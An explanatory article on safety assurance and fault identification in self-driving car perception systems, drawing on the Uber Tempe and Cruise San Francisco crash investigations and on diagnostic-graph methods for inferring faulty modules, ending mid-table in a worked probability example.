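# Safety assurance of perception in self-driving vehicles and the identification of unreliable modules

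## What perception does in a self-driving car and how it goes wrong

Perception is the part of a self-driving car's software that maintains the description of its surroundings the car uses to steer and brake. It takes in camera images, laser and radar measurements and usually a detailed map, and produces a list of what is on or near the road, where each thing is and how fast it is moving. Safety assurance of perception means collecting evidence that this list is good enough to drive on. This is hard because the list can be wrong even when the hardware works and the code runs as its programmers intended. Most perception systems also consist of several modules, each with its own job, so an engineer who finds an error in the list still has to find out where it arose.

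One well-documented death illustrates the whole chain. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. A driving system that Uber was still developing controlled the car, and a human operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out second by second what the system recorded about her and how the car responded.

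### From the sensors to the brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the conventional design as a chain of modules. Perception passes objects to prediction, prediction passes their expected movements to planning, planning passes a trajectory to control, and control operates the steering, throttle and brakes. Engineers can debug or replace one module without rebuilding the others.

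The Uber car had eleven cameras, eight radars and one lidar, a roof-mounted scanner that measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. In a typical system, a separate detector module handles each kind of sensor. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes the detectors of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The camera module runs images through a neural network, a program that has learned from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. The lidar module runs a second network on a cloud of measured points. The radar module takes the detections that the radar unit itself reports and converts their coordinates. Each module outputs a list of obstacles, with a three-dimensional box, a class such as car or bicycle, and a confidence score for each. A correct entry for the woman in Tempe would have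 had a person-sized box about ten feet from the median and the class "pedestrian".

Sensor fusion receives the separate lists, works out which entries belong to the same object and produces a single list. Tracking connects an object's entries over time and derives its speed and heading. (Apollo tracks obstacles within each sensor's list before fusion; other designs differ.)

Prediction receives the tracked objects and produces the paths they may take over the next several seconds. The Uber software combined an object's tracking history with a typical goal for its class. It normally assigned a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of following that lane, but it assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still use the pedestrian's measured velocity to predict a crossing, as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Planning receives the predicted paths and, if one crosses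 the car's own path, produces a new trajectory that avoids the conflict. Control then applies the brakes to follow that trajectory.

Antonante and colleagues represent a perception system as a directed graph, with one set of nodes for modules and another for outputs. An arrow runs from each module to each output it produces, and from each output to any module that uses it. Exactly one module produces each output, but that module may not be the source of an error in it. For example, a fusion module can combine its inputs correctly and still output the wrong position for a pedestrian because the detectors located the pedestrian incorrectly.

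### Errors in the obstacle list

A failure mode is a specific way in which a module or an output can be wrong. At any instant, each failure mode is either active or inactive, and an output is failing if at least one of its failure modes is active. Antonante and colleagues use three failure modes for a list of obstacles. A misdetection means that the list omits a real obstacle or includes a ghost, an obstacle that does not exist. A misposition means that an obstacle is on the list but in the wrong place, by more than 2.5 metres in their experiments. A misclassification means that an obstacle is in the right place but has the wrong class, such as a pedestrian listed as a bicycle.

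The 2.5-metre limit is generous. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, set the critical position error at about 1 metre, which is enough to put a car in the wrong lane or a pedestrian beside the road when she is on it. An error of 2 metres would therefore fall within the 2.5-metre limit but be dangerous by their standard. They treat velocity errors separately and consider them critical from about 3 metres per second, roughly the difference between a pedestrian who is standing and one who is moving. The direction of a position error also matters, because a car that places a pedestrian too far away will brake late, while one that places her too close will only be cautious.

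Buerkle and colleagues do not count ghosts as safety-critical, since a ghost leads to needless braking or swerving rather than a real collision. The Tempe crash gives some reason to doubt this, because even if each false alarm is harmless, the system's design to guard against them made it slow to react to a real person. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, so they made the system suppress braking for one second whenever it detected an emergency, which gave it time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over. In Tempe, this delay used up one of the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Another rule then prevented full braking, because full braking within the system's limits could no longer avoid the collision.

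The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash but never classified her correctly. The NTSB's timeline follows.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Left lane and static, alternating |
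| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing classes caused errors in later stages of processing. The Uber software discarded an object's tracking history each time its class changed, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new object. Whenever a class lasted long enough for a history to form, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or a cyclist would.

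The system limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. At 44 miles per hour, the car would travel about 25 metres while the braking built up and another 16 before it stopped. At its original speed, it would cover that distance in a little over two seconds, so a correct path prediction at any point in the first three seconds after the radar detection would have left room to stop. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed. That change alone would probably have made the same misclassifications matter much less. This supports a complaint in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that engineers may tune perception modules to detection scores that are only weakly related to what planning needs.

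### Causes, and why some of them are silent

Sometimes a component breaks or a programmer makes a mistake. Buerkle and colleagues mention software and hardware bugs, and computing errors that cosmic radiation causes in chips. A computer can catch many of these problems because engineers can specify in advance that a sensor must deliver data, a calculation must finish on time, and a value must lie within its permitted range. In the Uber car, a sensor error or a problem with data recording could make the system disengage suddenly and sound an alert. Such checks can still miss some bugs, such as a mistake in a coordinate conversion that produces normal-looking numbers.

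Other errors come from a limit of the design, which engineers call a functional insufficiency. For example, low sun shines into the camera and the woman's outline disappears in the glare, although the camera is intact and the image file is valid. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) gives the example of satellite positioning, which becomes unreliable near tall buildings. Software has such limits too. The NTSB found that the Uber system's design made no provision for jaywalking pedestrians. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists missed detections, fog, rain and sunlight among hazards "without system faults". Research on monitoring uses the word "fault" more broadly, to include any wrong result from software that runs correctly.

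A learned model can also receive inputs unlike its training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. For example, a network trained on few images of people pushing bicycles at night may fail on such an image. This example is hypothetical; the NTSB attributed the misclassifications in Tempe to a design that did not account for jaywalking. These failures can overlap with those caused by design limits, since an image full of glare may also be unlike anything in the training set. The remedies differ, because more varied training data can help a network recognize an unfamiliar figure but cannot restore an outline that the camera did not capture.

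Neither glare nor an unfamiliar figure produces an error message, because error messages come from checks against things the programmers could specify. Here every such check passes because the image arrives, the network performs its multiplications, and the result is a well-formed list. The list does not match the street, but the car has no correct description of the street to compare it with. A list that omits the woman looks exactly like the list for an empty road. A confidence score cannot settle whether the list is correct, since the same network produces the score. In Tempe, the system reported no sensor or system failure during the whole trip.

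Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, software that checks perception while the car is driving. The monitor that Buerkle and colleagues built divides the surroundings into a grid, marks the cells where lidar measurements indicate an obstacle, and compares them with the object list. An occupied cell that no listed object covers suggests a missed obstacle, while a listed object over empty cells suggests a ghost. The monitor also checks for physically implausible motion, such as a sudden jump or an impossible acceleration. It is deliberately simpler than the system it checks, and Buerkle and colleagues accept that it can catch only some errors. It might well have passed the object list in the Tempe crash, where perception's errors were more in classifying the woman than in locating her. A failed check also shows only that something is wrong, and identifying the module responsible is harder.

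### Who has to react

Designers restrict a system to its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions they designed it for. Uber confined testing in Tempe to mapped routes, speeds of at most 45 miles per hour, and weather without heavy rain or snow, but did not restrict lighting. The software enforced the limits of the map, while the operator had to watch the weather. The woman crossed a mapped road on a dry night, which was inside this domain, but the designers had not provided for a pedestrian crossing as she did.

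When a vehicle can no longer drive safely, it needs a fallback. It may hand over to a person or bring itself to a safe stop through what the European Commission calls a minimal risk manoeuvre. The fallback needs a trigger, which a silent perception error does not provide.

How much this matters depends on who is driving. The usual scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5, comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by the engineering association SAE International. Up to Level 2, the car may steer and brake, but a human driver must supervise all the time and brake if the camera misses a pedestrian. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) reported that the standard's latest revision was meant to clarify that these levels are not autonomous.

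Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task while engaged and so must cope with their own perception errors. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it, but a system that has missed a pedestrian has no basis for requesting help. At Level 4, the system performs the fallback itself within its operational design domain, and at Level 5 it can do so wherever a human could drive.

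Uber had designed the Tempe car's system to drive by itself along a set route, but during testing the operator was the main safeguard in an emergency. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash; she had looked down towards her phone 23 times in the last three minutes. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing causes. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking, a driver-assistance feature, was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that feature active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the rest. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it is better evidence about braking than about perception.

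### How authorities oversee these vehicles

Public authorities have three main ways to control the risk, and one country may combine them. The European Union requires approval before sale, for which an approval authority or its technical service assesses the automated driving system against set requirements. The US federal method is self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates suspected defects afterwards and can order a recall. The third way is to require an operating permit. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) describes permits for which a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles at each stage for light vehicles. The company must also submit a safety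 case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe.

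## Why designers and regulators want to know which module failed

Fault detection means deciding whether anything in the perception system is wrong, while fault identification means deciding which module or output is wrong, and in what way. Suppose the camera module lists a cyclist ahead of the car and the lidar module lists nothing at that spot. A monitor that compares the two lists can detect a fault immediately, because they cannot both be right, but identifying the fault takes more evidence. The car should brake if the lidar module missed a real cyclist, but braking could cause a rear-end crash if the camera module listed a cyclist who isn't there.

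A faulty output is one that does not match reality, but the module that produced it is faulty only if the error began there. In a 2020 example from Antonante and colleagues, several modules estimate a car's position. One uses satellite signals, another matches the lidar scan to a map, others measure the car's motion, and a final module merges the estimates. If tall buildings distort the satellite signal, the satellite estimate and the merged position may both be faulty. Most engineers would trace the error to the satellite module, though some might say the merging module should have rejected such an odd estimate.

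In 2022 Antonante and colleagues proposed that identifying faulty modules is typically more informative for designers and regulators, while identifying faulty outputs is more useful for preventing accidents. A car has to detect unreliable outputs while it is driving. Engineers can check an output directly by testing whether it is plausible and agrees with other outputs, but they can rarely measure whether a module is failing and usually have to infer it.

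Their 2020 paper opened with two questions adapted from an earlier source. A developer asks whether the perception algorithm is interpreting its data reliably. A regulator asks, "Can I trace the steps that led to an accident" caused by an autonomous vehicle? Neither question is quite the same as asking which module failed. For example, an investigator could trace every step that led to a crash and still find that no single module was to blame.

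### What a designer would do with the answer

One reason to identify the failed module is to help the car choose a response while it is driving. The argument is that faults differ in severity, the safest response depends on what the car has lost, and the wrong response can itself cause harm. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, built its cars on this reasoning. In documents filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, Cruise (2024) describes five "degraded states". In the mildest, a car with a harmless malfunction finishes its shift. In the second, it completes its trip under tighter limits, and in the third, it pulls over. In the fourth, a car that has partly lost its main driving system uses a secondary one to slow down and steer away from places such as intersections. In the fifth, a car that has lost the main system completely stops quickly in its lane. A car that couldn't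 identify faults at all would have to treat every alarm as the worst case and stop in traffic.

For deciding how a car should drive, identifying faulty outputs matters more than identifying faulty modules. If the car's pedestrian list is unreliable, it should slow down whether the error began in the detector or in fusion. Information that the list of objects from its lidar is still reliable also helps, but this is again information about an output.

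A better reason to look for faulty modules is to guide development. Antonante and colleagues point out that a designer can use fault statistics to decide where to focus. Engineers have limited time, so they can work first on the modules that fail most often. But the module with the most faults doesn't necessarily cause the most harm. After the Tempe crash, counting misclassifications would have directed engineers to the classifier, when keeping the woman's tracking history might have been a quicker and more effective fix. Designers therefore also need to know which faults lead to dangerous driving.

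In *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) divide debugging into locating a fault, explaining how it produced the failure and repairing it. They found that researchers have studied debugging far less than testing, which only shows that a fault exists. The study concentrates on modular systems, partly because engineers can inspect each stage, which they cannot do when one network performs the whole task.

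Ordinary debugging methods do not transfer easily to driving systems. In one common method, engineers run many tests and rank pieces of code by how often they take part in failed runs compared with successful ones. But a driving system calls the same modules hundreds or thousands of times in a single scenario, and it is often unclear which calls went wrong. The car's actions also change what its sensors record next. If it brakes slightly late, every later image shows the pedestrian closer than she would have been otherwise, and by the time of the crash all the modules have been working on inputs affected by the first error. Engineers can also repeat a failed test with one element removed at a time. For example, they could simulate the Tempe crossing without the bicycle to see whether the network then recognizes a pedestrian.

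### What a regulator would do with it

After a crash, a regulator may want to know which module failed in order to judge whether other cars are likely to make the same error. If the car records what each module reported, investigators could compare those records with video and physical evidence, and this might show where the error entered. Antonante and colleagues add that a regulator might use information about specific faults to determine responsibility. They offer this as a motivation for their research, without evidence that regulators work this way. In the United States, investigating a crash and determining responsibility are partly separate tasks. The NTSB investigates crashes but does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

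Knowing which module failed also helps set the scope of a recall when vehicles share some modules and differ in others. If two manufacturers bought the same camera detector, a fault in it would concern both fleets, while a fault in one manufacturer's fusion software would concern only that manufacturer's cars. This is less useful for a company whose cars all run the same software, because the version number already defines the affected group. NHTSA (2023), the US road safety agency, recorded an April 2023 recall whose scope was set by software version, although the description of the defect pointed to prediction. It covered up to 300 Cruise vehicles, which could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles such as buses.

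A regulator also has to check that the remedy addresses the cause. Suppose a car brakes for objects that aren't there because its radar is badly aligned. The manufacturer could stop the unnecessary braking by making the system ignore all low-confidence detections, but the car might then miss more real pedestrians. A regulator who knew the radar was at fault could object to this remedy instead of accepting it because the braking had stopped.

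### Tempe: which repair would have mattered

The Tempe records are detailed enough to test these arguments. Besides the changing classes and the discarded tracking history, they show where the system lost other information. The radar had estimated the woman's speed, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no history and no measurable speed. According to the NTSB, the system prioritised some sensors over others when tracking objects and favoured recent observations. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as stationary and planned to steer to her right. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later that plan was no longer possible.

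The NTSB attributed the wrong path prediction to the combination of the misclassification, the discarded history and the lack of a goal for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Considering these causes separately helps a designer choose what to fix. Adding the missing goal alone would probably have achieved nothing, because the software would have assigned it only to an object it recognized as a pedestrian. Keeping the history could have helped even while the classification was wrong. A regulator told only that the company had "added jaywalking" would have had good reason to ask for more information.

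Uber made both changes and several others, then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the system recognized the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before that impact, which prevented the crash. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, and because it made all the changes at once, the result does not show which repair was necessary.

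The NTSB's conclusions were mostly about Uber as a company. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators for such encounters, but its software did not account for them. The company had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to safety. In the autumn before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two operators to one. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from limitations it should have anticipated, and that its inadequate safety culture led to poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators.

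The NTSB made six recommendations, all concerning safety management or public oversight. It did not recommend repairing any perception module, although Uber had already changed its software by then. The Tempe evidence does not support the 2020 claim by Antonante and colleagues that the root cause of such crashes is a lack of safety guarantees and formal monitoring tools. Better monitoring might have helped, but Uber already knew that people crossed there and could have acted on that knowledge without any new tool.

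### San Francisco: a collision on the wrong side

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan struck a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine Cruise's dealings with the authorities. It published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

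| Seconds from contact with the Cruise car | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The Cruise system correctly classifies her for the last time |
| −0.25 | The system begins to brake and steer right because it detects something ahead |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves forward again |
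| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts the car into a degraded state, which triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman. To avoid her, it would have had to command the brakes by the moment she landed in its lane. An investigator most needs to explain the car's movement after the collision.

When a Cruise car detected a collision, its software used the tracks of nearby objects from just before contact to determine where the impact had occurred. At that moment the woman lay so low in front of the car that the lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. For a side impact of this kind, it ordered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop, which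 would have kept the car still. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and drove the car on to find a better one, reaching 7.7 mph.

The system had classified the woman only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, much as the Uber system had kept reclassifying the woman in Tempe. Without module-level analysis, an investigator might reasonably have blamed this for the later movement, but Exponent ruled it out as a cause. The software treated every struck object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so a correct label would have changed nothing, whereas the position did matter.

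Exponent also wrote that the interactions were too complex to assign the incident a single root cause. It did name a root cause for the forward movement alone, the mistaken finding of a side collision, and listed the inaccurate track and the map label as contributing factors. It found no evidence of hardware failures or "software faults" that could have contributed. Exponent was evidently using "fault" in a narrow sense, since an inaccurate track is a fault in Antonante and colleagues' broader sense.

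At the final stop, the system detected that something was wrong without identifying what it was. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, one rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others, and a check on wheel speeds triggered the stop. Stopping was right, but the check did not indicate that a person was under the car. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the system detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

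Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, the form that US manufacturers file for a recall, names the component as the "Collision Detection Subsystem" and gives the cause only as "NR", presumably "not reported". Cruise described the remedy as an update to the same subsystem. However, Exponent had traced the error partly to the object track and the map, which the subsystem used but did not produce, so the update may not have corrected them. The update could make the car stay still whenever it could not confidently identify what it had hit. This would be a sensible repair, perhaps better than trying to perfect the tracks, but the same inaccurate tracks could still cause errors in other parts of the system. Cruise told regulators that a car with the update would have remained stationary in the October crash. To be confident of more than that,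 a regulator would want to see the update tested with other wrong tracks and other map errors.

A company can also recall software without naming any module. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* concerned cars that braked unexpectedly with another road user close behind. It listed both the component and the cause as "NR". Cruise said its remedy improved components in several systems, including perception, prediction and planning. Perhaps no single module was responsible, but an outsider could not judge from the form whether the changes matched the cause.

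### When every module meets its specification

In both crashes, investigators had at least one clearly wrong output to follow. In a harder, hypothetical case, a man in dark, wet clothes crosses an unlit road. The camera module misses him because he barely stands out from the background, and the lidar module misses him because his coat reflects too little laser light. The radar module detects him correctly, but fusion discards the detection because its designers designed it to ignore anything that only the radar reports. They did this because the radar often reported objects that weren't there, and the car kept braking for them.

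Suppose also that the specifications allow the camera and lidar modules each to miss one pedestrian in 100, and that extensive testing shows that both meet this limit. If the fusion module follows its rule exactly but the car still hits the man, it is unclear which module failed.

The camera, lidar and fused lists all omitted a real person, while the radar list was correct. Which modules were faulty depends on what counts as a fault. The camera and lidar modules were faulty if any wrong result counts, but no module was if only a breach of specification does. There is a stronger case for calling the fusion module faulty here than when all its inputs are wrong, because it received the correct result from radar and discarded it, although its specification required this.

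A detection by either the camera or the lidar would have prevented the crash, because two sensors would then have agreed. A fusion rule that trusted the radar would also have prevented it, so asking what would have prevented the crash does not identify a single failed module either. An engineer could choose any of these repairs. Changing the rule may be the quickest, but it would bring back the ghost detections and needless braking, so the choice depends on cost and risk as well as on how the crash happened.

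The mistake is probably in how the designers combined the specifications. If the camera and lidar modules missed people independently, both would miss the same person with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 crossings. But dark, wet clothing makes people harder for both sensors to detect. If the lidar module misses half of the people the camera module misses, both miss the same person with probability 0.01 × 0.5, or once in 200 crossings, which is fifty times as often. Each module can still meet its own limit of one in 100. Engineers call a condition that causes several modules to err at once a common-cause fault, and none of these specifications limits such faults.

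The case is also difficult for automatic identification. Some of Antonante and colleagues' methods look for the smallest set of faults that could explain the test results. Here the camera and lidar lists agree and the radar list differs, so the smallest explanation is that only the radar list is wrong. A monitor that relied only on these comparisons would identify the radar detector as faulty, even though it was the only one that had detected the man.

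A useful finding would therefore be a short account of how two detectors missed the man for the same reason, a third detected him, and fusion discarded that detection under a rule based on the assumption that such double misses were rare. This would answer the regulator's 2020 question about tracing the steps and show the designer what to reconsider, without naming a failed module.

### Objections to asking about modules

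Regulators need to know which module failed so they can judge whether a repair will work and whether other companies' cars have the same problem. Some critics would say a regulator need not care, because the manufacturer is responsible for the whole car. They seem right about responsibility, and a company that sells or operates a car should not escape a recall by blaming a supplier's camera, but this only settles who must repair the car. The US recall form has fields for the component, its manufacturer and the cause, although the Cruise filings show that a company can leave some of them unanswered.

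A more serious objection is that regulators should judge what the vehicle does. Pedestrians care whether the car stops, and a behavioural standard applies equally to every design, including those without separate modules. In San Francisco, Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating. That judgment is enough to condemn the car's behaviour without any knowledge of its object tracks or maps.

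In *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), the US agency NHTSA began with behaviour, an alleged defect that Cruise vehicles might not exercise appropriate caution around pedestrians. It also asked Cruise which sensors and subsystems had detected each collision, why the system had failed to detect or classify road users correctly, and when each classification changed, and it requested causes and design changes. The investigators evidently thought they needed internal details to evaluate the behaviour, but they requested them incident by incident and did not ask for a general ability to identify faulty modules.

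The outcome of the investigation supports both sides. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary from its defects office, covers 2,759 reports about Cruise vehicles, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Only five of those 1,113 were collisions between a Cruise vehicle and a pedestrian, and three caused injury. With so few collisions, a regulator can learn little from behaviour alone, so an explanation of each one is valuable. However, the agency had asked about caution around pedestrians in general, and the recall of 950 vehicles dealt only with what a car does after a collision. NHTSA closed the case partly because Cruise had ceased operations, so it never had to decide whether repairing one subsystem was enough. It seems better to use behaviour to decide whether a car is defective and internal evidence to judge a remedy.

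Naming a module can also hide a failure of the system or its managers. For example, saying of the Tempe crash that "the classifier was wrong" would be true but would leave out almost everything the NTSB thought important. The Exponent and Quinn Emanuel reports on Cruise also did not explain why the company's own safety work had missed the problem. Exponent did not review Cruise's overall safety systems or culture, and Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, left safety processes to people with engineering expertise. Quinn Emanuel did find management failings in what happened afterwards. By the time Cruise met officials the next day, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, but the company relied on a video to show this, and a poor internet connection disrupted the video in several meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other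 things. However, Smith (2024) pointed out that General Motors was also a client of the firm and that the firm's report described none of General Motors' internal discussions.

Investigators should treat a module fault as a reason to ask more questions. Once they know that the collision software misjudged the position of a person low in front of the car, they can ask whether anyone had required it to handle that case or tested whether it could. After the San Francisco crash, NHTSA asked Cruise whether its pre-crash requirements and tests had covered a vulnerable road user beneath the vehicle. Such a specific question also concerns the decision of the managers who approved the software, and it would be difficult to frame without some knowledge of what went wrong inside the system.

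Companies object that such details expose trade secrets. A description of what each module does, what it passes on and which thresholds it uses could help a competitor. Cruise said it had omitted confidential business information from the public version of Exponent's report. The omissions cover most of the description of perception and many of the pages on how the car interpreted the collision, including some section titles. The public can read that the woman's track was inaccurate, but not how inaccurate or why.

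A company can withhold information from the public without withholding it from the regulator. Under the US procedure, a company that wants confidential treatment must justify the request and give NHTSA both a complete version and a redacted public one, so the agency can see everything it needs. But outside researchers, other manufacturers and injured people cannot check the analysis or learn from it. Companies could probably disclose more than Cruise did without much commercial harm. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB published the system's successive classifications of the woman, the sensor behind most of them and the path that the software predicted, without printing any source code.

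## How a faulty module can be inferred from tests on outputs

A single disagreement between outputs does not show which of them is wrong, so identifying the faulty module takes several checks and a way of reasoning from their results. In 2022 Antonante and colleagues organised such checks into a structure they called a diagnostic graph. Their method treats each module as a black box, so engineers can apply it to a neural network without knowing how the network works.

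### Failure modes, tests and relations

Engineers begin by listing the failure modes of every module and output. Each failure mode becomes a node in the graph, with the value 1 if active and 0 if not. Antonante and colleagues monitored the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the fusion module in Apollo, Baidu's driving system. They gave each module one failure mode: an input unlike the training data for the camera and lidar detectors, a missed obstacle for the radar detector, and a wrong match between obstacles from different sensors for the fusion module. Each of the four outputs also had three failure modes (misdetection, misposition and misclassification), for a total of sixteen nodes.

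The engineers then add diagnostic tests, each of which passes or fails. The scope of a test is the set of failure modes that it checks. For example, a test of whether the camera and lidar lists contain the same obstacles has camera misdetection and lidar misdetection in its scope. Other tests check a single output. If software estimates the car's motion from successive lidar scans, one test can fail when a scan yields too few usable features, and another when the estimated motion is physically impossible for the car.

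The Apollo monitor used eighteen tests, because four outputs form six pairs and each pair had one test for each of the three output failure modes. All of them were simple:

- The misdetection test counted the obstacles on each list, within the area that both sensors covered and no more than 5 metres from a drivable lane. It failed if the counts differed.
- The misposition test matched each obstacle on one list with the nearest on the other and failed if any matched pair was 2.5 metres or more apart.
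- The misclassification test failed if two matched obstacles had different classes.

Counting objects can miss errors that cancel out. If the camera list omits a pedestrian but includes a ghost elsewhere, it has as many objects as a correct lidar list, and the misdetection test passes. The misposition test would then probably match the pedestrian with the ghost and fail, so the monitor would detect a fault but misclassify it.

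The complete list of test results at one moment is called the syndrome. Fault identification means working backwards from the syndrome to the failure modes that produced it. Engineers can also use relations between failure modes that they know before running any test, which Antonante and colleagues call a priori relations. For instance, two failure modes may exclude each other, or one may imply another. The most important relation here is that if an output has an active failure mode, the module that produced it must have one too. Without that relation, the eighteen tests would provide no information about modules, because they all compare outputs.

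### What a pass or a fail implies

The same syndrome can support different conclusions, depending on how reliable the tests are. Antonante and colleagues define three models of a test. (Their printed formula for Weak-OR seems to swap pass and fail, but their explanation of it is clear.)

| Active failure modes in the scope | OR | Weak-OR | Weaker-OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
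| Some but not all | Fail | Fail | Pass or fail |
| All | Fail | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |

An OR test is ideal but hard to build. Two classifiers trained on similar data may give a cyclist the same wrong label, and a test that compares their outputs then passes. The Weak-OR model allows for this, but it still requires the test to fail whenever one output is wrong and the other is right.

A real comparison can pass even when only one of the two outputs is failing. Suppose the camera list places a car 2.6 metres too far away and the lidar list places it 0.5 metres too far away. Only the camera list is failing by the 2.5-metre standard, but the two positions are just 2.1 metres apart, so the test passes. The Weaker-OR model is the easiest to satisfy because it allows either result when any failure mode in the test's scope is active. Under this model, a fail shows that at least one of those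 failure modes is active, but a pass doesn't show whether any are.

All three models rule out false alarms, which also occur in practice. For example, if two outputs had position errors of 2 metres and 1 metre in opposite directions, the test would fail although neither output is failing.

### The smallest explanation

The first inference method looks for the smallest set of active failure modes that is consistent with the syndrome and the a priori relations. It assumes that faults are uncommon, so one fault is a better explanation than three.

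In a simplified example, a car has three obstacle detectors, one each for camera, lidar and radar. A test compares each pair of their obstacle lists and checks for obstacles that are missing from one of the two. A deer is standing on the road, within range of all three sensors.

| Detectors that miss the deer | Camera and lidar test | Camera and radar test | Lidar and radar test | Smallest explanation |
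|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera fault |
| Camera and lidar | Pass | Fail | Fail | Radar fault |

The method works in the first case because a camera fault explains both failed tests, and any other explanation needs at least two faults, such as a lidar and a radar detector that both report the same ghost. In the second case, as with the man in dark, wet clothes, the method wrongly identifies the radar as faulty, because a single ghost would explain the test results while the true explanation needs two faults. A car that then ignored the radar would discard its only correct report.

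For Apollo, Antonante and colleagues wrote the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, here zeros and ones. They assumed Weaker-OR tests, so a failed test meant that at least one failure mode in its scope was active, while a passed test imposed no constraint. Integer programs can become very slow to solve as they grow, but a standard solver can easily handle tens or hundreds of failure modes.

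This method requires a list of failure modes, the scope of each test, a model of how the tests behave and the a priori relations. It needs no training data, which is useful for a system that has driven very little. However, it does not account for how likely each fault is. If a single test comparing camera and lidar fails, a camera fault and a lidar fault rank equally because each explains the failure with one fault, even if the camera detector errs ten times as often.

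### The most probable explanation

Probabilities can break such ties, and they also allow for false alarms. Antonante and colleagues use a model called Noisy-OR. For each failure mode *i* in a test's scope, *dᵢ* is the probability that the test detects the failure when it is active, and *aᵢ* is the probability that the failure mode sets off a false alarm when it is inactive. The probability that the test passes is

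$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_i (1-d_i)^{f_i}\,(1-a_i)^{1-f_i}$$

where *fᵢ* is 1 for an active failure mode and 0 for an inactive one. Each active failure mode contributes a factor of 1 − *d*, and each inactive one a factor of 1 − *a*.

This example uses invented but plausible numbers for one comparison between camera and lidar. For both failure modes, the detection probability is 0.9 and the false-alarm probability is 0.05. Before the test, the camera list has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and the lidar list a 1 per cent chance, independently. If neither is wrong, the test passes with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and fails with probability 0.0975. If only the camera list is wrong, it passes with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and fails with probability 0.905.

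The last column shows the probability of each explanation after the test fails. Each value is the explanation's prior probability multiplied by the probability of a fail under that explanation, then divided by 0.1216, the sum of these products.

| Explanation | Probability before the test | Probability of a fail | Probability after the fail |
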